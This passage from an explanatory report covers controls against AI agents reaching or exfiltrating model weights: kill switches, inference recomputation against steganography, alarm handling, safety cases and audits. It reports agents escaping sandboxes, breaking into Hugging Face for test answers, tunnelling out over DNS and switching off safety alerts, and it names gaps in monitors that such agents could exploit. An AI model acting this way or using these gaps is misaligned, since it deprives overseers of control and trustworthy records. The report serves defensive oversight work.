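4. If a person or a monitoring system stops the job, Control Room marks the ID as stopped, and the engines refuse its later requests.

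The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent approvals to handle the traffic. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly change the code of their jobs, while the company has only a few versions of its inference code. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the check switched off. These searches are very important for finding an unauthorised copy, because a copy on an unregistered engine never sends Control Room a request for approval.

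A register also misses unauthorised work inside an approved job. If an agent uses its own job's ID to start extra instances, their requests look like the rest of that job's traffic. Limiting the number of instances per job would help, though research jobs vary so much in size that the limit might have to be loose. The register doesn't record when an agent reads or alters a checkpoint without running it. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the separate system that serves customers is already more centralised and that staff can take models down quickly there.

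### Looking for hidden data in a model's answers

The thief in Brown's estimate hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to customers, a technique called steganography. The answers could read normally, and the volume of outgoing data would not change.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes recomputing a model's answers to limit weight exfiltration. A server picks each token from the probabilities it has calculated, using random numbers generated from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole series. Anyone with the prompt, the weights and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked.

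Suppose the candidates are "sat" with probability 0.50, "lay" with 0.30 and "slept" with 0.20. In one common method, the server assigns each word a range between 0 and 1, so "sat" covers 0 to 0.50, "lay" covers 0.50 to 0.80, and "slept" covers 0.80 to 1. If the random number is 0.62, the server should return "lay". If it returned "slept", it did not run the model correctly.

But two honest runs can also differ. Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may come out slightly different from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. The probability of "sat" might be 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in the next. This makes no difference if the random number is 0.62, but if it is 0.5000, the first run picks "sat" and the second picks "lay". The two answers may differ completely from then on, because each token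 depends on the ones before it.

The researchers measured this variation by sending OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. They arranged the answers in a tree that branches wherever answers diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one next token, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8% of the points had only one next token. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from conditions in a large, busy service.

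The detector makes use of the fact that honest differences are small and rare:

1. A logging system records every prompt, answer and seed, and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random. It feeds the prompt and the complete answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. Each position uses the tokens that the customer actually received, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.
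3. For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick it with that seed, allowing for small numerical differences. With a random number of 0.5000, both "sat" and "lay" get a good score, while "slept" scores close to zero.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the token counts as suspicious if it was among the model's top candidates (the top eight in the main results) and as dangerous if it was not. The researchers added this ranking because the score alone gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of honest tokens from their largest model.

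The one-pass check takes less chip time than generating the answer again, because chips typically run at three to five times lower utilisation when they generate tokens one by one.

An answer that passes could still contain hidden data, but the detector limits how much. Let *A_t* be the set of tokens it would accept at position *t*. An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm has to choose from that set, so

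hidden bits in an answer ≤ the sum of log₂|*A_t*| over all positions

An attacker can encode one bit at a position with two acceptable tokens and nothing at a position with only one. The researchers roughly estimate that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, which would limit the attacker to an average of 0.02 bits per token. An attacker who could choose freely from the whole vocabulary could encode about 16 bits per token.

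The tests covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5%. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, from about one day to more than 200 days in the paper's example of a 1-terabyte model. Results were slightly worse for prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

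The factor of 200 probably overstates how much the detector helps. It appears to compare the detector with an attacker who can send any tokens, but an attacker who has to produce readable text can hide much less even without the detector. The 200-day estimate also assumes uncompressed weights, and 16-fold compression would reduce it to about 12 days. The limit is based on ordinary prompts, and the paper leaves open how much more an attacker could hide by choosing prompts that produce many near-ties between tokens.

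The method also needs a verification server that the attacker does not control, complete logs, a secret random choice of which answers to check, and seeds that the attacker cannot influence. It does not cover other channels, such as the timing of messages, or a model that reveals its own weights in correctly computed answers. If an agent reads values from a checkpoint with a tool and repeats them in its answer, the recomputation matches because the server has run the model correctly, and only the file log would show what happened. The method could still help reveal altered weights on an inference server, because a modified model would often pick different tokens than the trusted copy would.

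### A thousand false alarms a day

If a developer checks 10 million answers a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of them, the result is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

Reviewing 1,000 false alarms a day at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, which would occupy about 31 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. The developer would need about 44 people to cover weekends as well. Even if ten more alarms a day were real, about 99% would be false, and reviewers who dismiss 99 alarms out of 100 are likely to become careless.

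The published false-alarm rate is hard to use because *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives it as below 10⁻² (1%) in its summary and as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. Both figures are per token, so longer answers are more likely to be falsely flagged. If errors are independent, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 0.01%, and over 99% at a rate of 1%. Even at the lower rate, a developer that raised an alarm for every answer with at least one flagged token would get nearly half a million false alarms a day.

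Developers therefore have to group the scores, for example by server or by customer, before anyone responds to them. Suppose the 1,000 false alarms are spread at random over 1,000 servers, so each server averages one a day. The chance that a particular server has ten or more in a day is about 1 in 9 million, so this would happen somewhere in the service about once in 25 years. A server with ten alarms would deserve immediate attention. But real errors are not this independent, because a faulty chip or a software update can produce a burst of flags from one server. Someone then has to work out whether the cause is a bug or a theft. The right grouping also depends on how an attacker spreads the data, which the developer does not know in advance, and the paper does not recommend a grouping.

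Developers can also check only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per answer, checking 12,460 answers a day would produce about one false alarm a day. If fewer answers carry hidden data, the sample has to be larger.

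A second automatic check can also reduce the load on staff. If it wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a hundred, staff have ten false alarms to review instead of 1,000. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Recomputing an answer with the same software may well repeat the same error, while the server's file and network logs are separate evidence.

OpenAI monitors its agents in several stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers first screen the model's internal activity. A reviewer model then checks the flagged conversations and tool use, and an agent investigates whatever the reviewer flags. The reviewer also checks a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screening, which should give OpenAI some idea of how much the classifiers miss. Activity from frontier training runs and internal coding work goes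 straight to the reviewer because of how sensitive the classifiers are.

OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the company has not published how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were due to false alerts. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many alarms its staff have to handle.

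Automated reviewers can also be misaligned. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic stated in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves shown misaligned behaviour. A person should therefore make the final check on the few alarms that concern weights, using records that no agent could have edited.

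### After an alarm

Each emergency measure stops something different. Cutting the suspect machine's network connections interrupts any transfer under way and keeps the agent from reaching other machines. Revoking the agent's credentials prevents new logins with them, but sessions that are already open may continue until someone ends them. Stopping the agent's instances prevents it from deciding on any further steps.

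But stopping the instances may leave the agent's programs running. CIOL notes that an OpenAI research job can continue after Control Room has cut off its model output. If an agent had already started a program that copies a checkpoint, that program would no longer need the model. Staff therefore have to cut the connections as well, and probably first. Before switching off the machine, they should also save the logs and the contents of its memory, because the memory would otherwise be lost. They can then work out which checkpoints and secrets the agent could have reached, replace the keys, and check the weights for changes.

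Someone also has to be willing to stop valuable work on uncertain evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI set a rule that the responsible teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm. This is a good default because doubt leads to a pause. In September, however, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot service. According to Diario TI, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

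Investigating an incident depends on logs that the agent could not change. An agent with administrator control of a machine can edit any log stored on it, and in July OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Each machine should therefore send its records immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but lets no one change or delete old ones. The people and agents who run the monitored machines should have no administrator rights on that system.

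*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests a way to detect tampering with logs. The logging system computes a short fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one is left. Changing any record changes the final fingerprint. The key that signs the fingerprints exists only on the logging device, and other systems keep copies of the fingerprints they have received, so an attacker would have to break into many systems at once to hide a change. A second log of this kind could list every checkpoint's fingerprint. A server would compute a checkpoint's fingerprint when loading it, and an altered file would not match. Such a log can't show whether a record was true when it was written, so the recording device has to be separate from the server it monitors.

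### Live blocking, later review and reported coverage

Monitoring can block actions before they happen or review them afterwards. Anthropic introduced a classifier that checks for signs that a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. Captain Compliance reports that the system can block the command before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI's reviewer checks frontier training runs and internal coding work at the end of each turn, after the agent's commands have run. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

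Whether later review is fast enough depends on the kind of access. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes, so an alarm after 15 minutes would come too late. The connection could carry 44 gigabytes even in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it could send only about 1 gigabyte in two and a half hours. Later review can also be enough for altered weights if the developer has an intact copy and nobody has used the altered one. But nobody can undo an unauthorised read, so the weight store should block it immediately, which is fairly easy because the store only has to check a list.

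Live blocking is riskier where the decision requires judgement, because every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. With inference verification, a developer can either hold each answer until it passes, which delays customers, or check a sample afterwards, in which case a fast leak spread over thousands of servers might be over before anyone responds.

In August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring of all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required monitoring of all tool use by its newer Astra model. By late October, the system covered all internal traffic of the coding agent Codex and most workloads of models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In a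 simulation of the July incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real break-in at Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident it used for the test.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, and in all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic acknowledges in a filing dated 26 October that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. These statements concern model behaviour and do not count reads of checkpoint files, so even complete coverage of this kind would not establish that a developer has a record of every account that opened a model's weights.

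## What would documented assurance contain?

Even a developer with a record of every account that opened its weights would need to convince others that the record was complete and that the other controls worked. The evidence is scattered because one team runs the checkpoint store, another the network and a third the alarms, and each knows mainly its own part. Documented assurance brings their evidence together and explains why it supports the claim that a model could not reach its weights.

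### Policy, control and assurance

A policy is a rule about what should happen, a control enforces the rule, and assurance is evidence that the control works. At the invented company with the access table, the policy might forbid agents to open a checkpoint without authorisation. The control is the setting in the checkpoint store that refuses requests made under agents' identities. Assurance would include a copy of that setting from the live system and the record of a test in which the store refused a checkpoint request made under an agent's identity.

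AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as protocols that leading companies adopt to keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might circumvent oversight.

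METR has also written a template that any developer may copy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). For models that could sabotage their developer, it calls for "model weight security sufficient to prevent model self-exfiltration" and limits on agents' permissions. This is a sensible policy, but a developer could adopt the whole text without changing any permissions. An engineer may also set up a good control without recording its purpose, and a colleague may later remove it because it slows down a test.

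### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is the usual format for assurance where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose the claim is that sandboxes have no route to the checkpoint store, and the evidence is a list of 400 failed connection attempts. The developer has to argue that 400 failures are enough because the tester tried every kind of sandbox and every known address, and nobody has changed the network since. Without that argument, the reader has to guess what the test results prove.

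The practice spread after disasters such as the 1988 explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that platform operators submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. Operators, who had previously mostly had to follow detailed rules, now had to identify the hazards of their own platforms and argue that they had dealt with them.

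A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had treated the job as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. A developer that has never had a known leak of weights could easily make the same mistake.

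*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers, too, should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Covering development matters here because a model in training can access its own weights long before any customer uses it.

What the argument looks like depends on why the developer thinks the system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four possible reasons:

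- Inability: the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the measures around the model would prevent the outcome.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the outcome but will behave as its developer intends.
- Deference: other AI systems, which have earned people's trust, judge the model to be safe.

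Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the cleanest argument for the safety of models at that time was probably inability, meaning that a model isn't capable of causing the harm. It added that there was no obvious way yet to make a safety case against certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. Inability is no longer a credible argument for the most capable agents, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in 2026. A developer who claims that a model could not reach its weights therefore has to make a control argument, which means showing that the controls would hold against that model.

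### A worked file for model M

The documentation has to support the claim that, between 1 January and 30 June, no instance of model M could, without authorisation, read M's weights, copy them out, run them as another instance, or alter them. Nobody can test this claim directly, so the developer has to break it into smaller claims that people can check.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who produces it | What would defeat it |
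|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed every copy of the weights | Inventory, storage search, attestation reports | Storage team; a separate team does the search | A compressed copy, a forgotten backup, a supplier's copy |
| No agent identity can read or alter a listed copy, unless it is on the authorised list | Permissions exported from the live systems, log of changes | Access team; an auditor traces indirect access | Another account that the agent can act through |
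| No sandbox has a route to a listed copy | Connection tests from inside each kind of sandbox | Testers from outside the team that built it | A shared service, a software flaw, a kind of sandbox that nobody tested |
| A cap limits outgoing data on every route | Attempted transfer of a dummy file | Network team, with a tester choosing the routes | An exempt link, a slow transfer |
| Staff would notice a breach within 30 minutes | Log sample, unannounced drills | Monitoring team; an auditor plans the drills | An agent that can switch off the alarm |

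The inventory gives the location, owner and fingerprint of each copy of the weights. The storage team can compile it, but its engineers will tend to look where they expect copies to be, so a separate team should search all storage for very large files. A search for known fingerprints would miss compressed or fine-tuned copies, because their fingerprints are different. For copies in server memory, the inventory should match the attestation reports the servers sent to the key service.

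Suppose the search finds a compressed copy of the weights that an engineer made in March. Adding it to the inventory isn't enough, because anyone relying on the file also needs to know that the developer's claim to have listed every copy was false from March until the search.

The record of permissions has to come from the live systems, because a design document shows only what somebody intended. The access team could export the permissions every night, which makes 181 exports over the six months. A permission that an engineer grants at 10 a.m. and removes at 4 p.m. the same day would appear in none of them, so the file also needs the log of changes. An auditor then follows the links between accounts. At the invented company, the auditor would find the coding agent's route through the training service, which the company would have to close before it could honestly make this sub-claim.

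To test a sandbox, the tester starts one exactly as an agent's job would and runs a script that tries to connect to the checkpoint store, the inference servers' maintenance logins and every shared service. The tester then runs the same script on a machine that is supposed to have access. If the connections fail there too, the store may have been offline, so the failures inside the sandbox don't show that the sandbox blocked access.

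The script also has to try unusual routes. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 used DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, according to Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*. A script that tried only ordinary web connections would have missed this route. After the incident, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the agent.

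No script covers routes that nobody has thought of, so skilled people or models have to look for them. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training environment. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reported that these models had found gaps even in its strengthened containment. Such findings belong in the file, along with the repairs and the results of a repeat test. They make the file more credible, because a report with no findings could mean either that the sandbox is good or that the tester is weak.

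To test the cap on outgoing data, a tester tries to send out a file of random numbers as large as the weights. Random data is a good stand-in because it doesn't compress and a leak would do no harm. With a 1-terabyte file and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer should stop after 1% of the file. The tester repeats this on each route, including the links for logs, backups and maintenance. A second test should stay under the cap. If the tester sends 9 gigabytes a day for 30 days, 270 gigabytes leave without reaching the daily limit, and only someone watching the running total would notice.

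Detection is harder to document because it depends on people. An auditor can check the logs in two ways. They can sample 50 checkpoint reads from the log and look for the authorisation behind each one, to find reads that nobody approved. They can also read ten harmless test files at known times and look for those reads in the log, to test whether the log is complete. The second check is easy to forget, but the first is of little use without it, because a sample from the log can't include reads that were never logged.

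In unannounced drills, a tester behaves like an escaped agent and records how long the staff take to respond. A perfect score on 20 drills is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team that notices only 86% of breaches in time would still pass all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The file also has to define when the timed period starts and ends. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Adding the 30 minutes that staff have to rule out a false alarm gives an hour at most, but that hour starts when the concern surfaces, which may be long after the breach. It is also only a target. In the DNS incident, the alarm came quickly, but the run continued for hours. M's developer could pass its 30-minute test in a similar case and still lose the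 weights, so a better sub-claim would also give a time for stopping the breach.

Agents can also interfere with the alarm. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. M's developer should therefore send a test signal through the alarm system every few minutes and treat a missing signal as an alarm. The file should also record who noticed each real incident first. In a May 2026 case that Playtech describes, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model that was misusing a GitHub login token, but the researcher working with the model had noticed before the alert.

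Even if all five sub-claims are true, the main claim could still be false, because none of them covers an extra instance of M that an agent starts with a stolen credential. The developer needs a sixth sub-claim, that every running instance matches an approved entry in a register. The evidence would come from chip measurements and a search for unregistered inference servers. An agent might also deceive an employee who has legitimate access. The developer could test for this with drills in which someone sends staff plausible but improper requests for weights, or it could remove "a deceived employee" from the main claim and admit that this weakens the claim.

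### Exceptions, signature and expiry

The end of the file might look like this:

> There are two exceptions. Two research agents may read three named checkpoints of M until 31 March, which the head of research approved on 4 January. One backup system does not yet log reads; its owner will replace it by 30 April. Some risk remains, because anyone with administrator control of the key service could defeat both the permissions and the encryption, and no test covered a flaw in the processors themselves. The chief security officer, who has the authority to stop all use of M, signed this statement. It is valid until 30 September, or until a new version of M scores higher on hacking tests, an agent gets a new tool or network connection, weights move to a new site or supplier, or an agent leaves its sandbox, whichever comes first.

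Exceptions need an owner and an end date because otherwise they tend to become permanent. In this example, the backup system does not log reads, so for four months nobody can tell from the logs whether an account opened the backup copy. This is a serious exception, and someone who saw only the five sub-claims would not know about it.

In the section on remaining risk, the authors have to write down their concerns. An empty section would be a bad sign. The section also lets the person who signs the document decide whether the risk is acceptable, which is a separate task from estimating it.

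The signatory should be someone who can stop the model's use and is accountable for a false statement. If a committee signs, each member can more easily assume that someone else has read the evidence. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group may review its safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. METR's template is stricter for models that can do a substantial share of AI research. Under METR's template, a governance board and an outside organisation should both approve a safety case that such a model will not sabotage the company before it is used internally.

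An assurance file needs an expiry date because people will treat it as evidence about periods after the one it covers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding is valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, major changes and serious incidents would trigger extra ones, and software would continuously check settings that change often.

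METR's template requires a review of the whole framework at least once a year or after a material change. A list of permissions needs review more often than once a year, though that interval may be fine for a policy. Developers are most likely to miss the need for a review when they introduce a more capable model, because the controls haven't changed. Last quarter's test report is still accurate, but the new model may find a flaw in the sandbox that the earlier tester could not.

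An incident should also stop the work that relied on the file. After the DNS incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A developer with a file like this could use such a pause to find out which sub-claim had failed and which other systems relied on it.

### Who checks the file, and over what period

A statement by the developer is the easiest kind of assurance to produce. The developer's engineers know the systems better than anyone else and can update the statement quickly. But they also have reasons to be optimistic, and a reader who sees only "we restrict access to model weights" can't tell how many exceptions there are.

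An internal auditor works for the company but not for the team that built the controls, and ideally reports to the board. This auditor can see everything, including details that would help an attacker, and can export the permissions without asking the access team for a copy. But the company still pays the auditor, and a finding that delays a major release will be unpopular.

An outside auditor is more independent but usually has less access. Brundage and colleagues would protect that independence by making auditors disclose financial ties, setting waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standardising terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced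 OpenAI's support for two California bills, one on independent assessors and one on standards for AI auditors.

How much an outside assessor can publish depends on its contract with the developer. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

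Apollo will assess whether training has rewarded models for working against OpenAI's intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. These are valuable questions, but none is about access to weights. A finding that models "have not attempted" subversion would support a claim that they did not do it, but would leave open whether they could. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but considers them weaker than Altman's September promise of evaluators with the same access as employees.

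The period an audit covers matters as much as who performs it. An auditor who examines the controls on one date can establish that they are well designed and were in place that day. To find out whether they kept working, the auditor has to look at records from several months. Accountants who audit the security of cloud companies call a report on the first kind of audit a Type 1 report and a report on the second kind a Type 2 report.

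Suppose a software fault switches off the second-person approval for weights on 9 of the 181 days. An auditor who checks one random day has a 5% chance of picking one of those nine, and checking 25 random days raises the chance of including at least one to 75%. For records that software can compare, such as the nightly exports of permissions, the auditor can check all 181 days.

An auditor needs to look at the design of the controls first, and then at whether they worked every day, because months of good records don't make up for a poor design. The invented company's checkpoint store could have denied the coding agent access every day for six months while the route through the training service stayed open.

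### AI Assurance Levels

Two outside audits can differ greatly in how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art.
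- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions that the auditor has to take for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
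- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

For M, an auditor at AAL-1 might read the inventory and permissions that the developer had exported and check that they support the sub-claims. At AAL-2, the auditor might run the export, choose which days to check and interview the engineers who approve exceptions. Neither audit could rule out a second checkpoint store that the developer had left off every list, which would take AAL-4. For now, even a good outside audit of M's file depends on the developer not hiding a copy.

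The AALs are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how strong the protection is. An AAL describes how sure the auditor can be of the findings, so an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's protection is poor.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors examine the company as a whole, because an auditor who studies one part in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about overall risk. This is clearly right for access to weights, because the routes to them run through many teams' systems. Auditors who examine all of those systems need access to secrets that the company can't publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get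 a shortened one.

Some of the paper's more than 40 contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. That isn't a reason to reject the levels, and the contributors openly say that the top two don't yet exist in practice.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, three days after it reported the DNS incident. The paper proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

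The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards. To make misbehaviour less likely, developers would check their training data for tasks that reward cheating, and would penalise models that exploit the test environment. They would track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which a run may not go ahead. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its plans from the people who monitor it.

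To contain the model, developers would analyse whether it is safe to attack their own sandboxes and research infrastructure using checkpoints from the training run, and then do so repeatedly. They would also test every service the model could access during training, which should catch shared services like the one OpenAI's agents exploited in July. A live monitor would alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. Developers would store transcripts of agents' actions in a system that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

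Much of this would belong in M's file. The attacks on the sandbox are evidence about routes to the weights, the automatic pause is a control that drills can test, and an auditor can sample the unalterable transcripts. Using checkpoints from the same run is a particularly good idea because the tester has roughly the same abilities as the model the sandbox has to contain. This assumes that the checkpoint tries its hardest and reports what it finds.

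OpenAI, which had earlier proposed safety cases, wrote on 18 November that it had introduced them as a process, and that a model needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal deployment and from there to customers. At the end of that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

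The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. An engineer who asks a coding agent to compare two checkpoints in a shared folder is using a model in internal deployment. M's developer could follow every guideline during training and still need separate evidence about that agent's access to the folder.

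## What do laws require, and what have developers published?

The European Union's AI Act would require the developer of model M to document much of what is in the file described above, but in support of a weaker claim. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to keep the "systemic risks" from those models acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply.

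The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers weights. Meta is not on the list of signatories, so it has to show compliance another way. Samwald and colleagues state that even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

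### Who the weights have to be safe from

In Commitment 6 of the chapter, signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle". The protection must make the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable.

The developer first writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and anyone else the developer expects. The Code sets the strength of the first group at about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This group resembles the crime syndicates that RAND's SL3 should stop.

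The Code defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, together with accidental leaks. A signatory's Security Goal is therefore incomplete under the Code if it covers only human insiders. But the Code does not specify how capable an insider the developer must assume, so a developer could assume a weak one.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards, announced two months before the Code came out, were meant to resist "basic insiders." A Security Goal that covered only those insiders would exclude research agents that work with loaded checkpoints, even though these agents have the easiest route to the weights.

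The word "hostile" is also a problem, because an agent could open a checkpoint without meaning any harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find test answers, and an agent's reason for opening a checkpoint could be just as mundane. A developer should treat unauthorised access as an insider threat whatever the agent was trying to do, since nobody can write an access rule that depends on motive.

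Commitment 6 of the Code exempts models less capable than a downloadable one. The exemption applies to each version of a model separately, so a developer could exempt a small variant and still have to protect the main model. This partly addresses the worry about weak models that can write to a stronger version's files, because the stronger version is still covered and its developer must count the exempt model as a possible insider.

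### The measures for unreleased weights

Appendix 4 of the Code pairs each security objective with a measure for achieving it. A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. To protect "unreleased model parameters", the Code lists:

- a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them
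- access management on those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption in storage and transport "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security and keys on a dedicated security chip
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- restricted entry to data centres, with inspections for unauthorised people and devices

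The Code does not define "unreleased". The word most sensibly means weights the developer has not published, even if customers already use the model online, because Commitment 6 applies until the weights are publicly downloadable or securely deleted.

The controls on this list are a good defence against thieves, but they would not have stopped the coding agent that could open forty checkpoints when it only had to compare two. The shared folder would be in the registry. Copying a checkpoint to the research machine would not trigger the alert, because that machine is a managed device. The storage system would decrypt the files for the agent because it was using the engineer's account.

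A second group of measures, on interfaces to the weights, deals with this case better. Signatories explicitly authorise "only required software and persons" and check these authorisations at least every six months. An agent is software, so the developer would have to decide which agents need access, and this agent should have no access to the 38 checkpoints that its task didn't require. But if an engineer gave an agent access in January, nobody would have to review it until July, after the end of the period that M's file covers.

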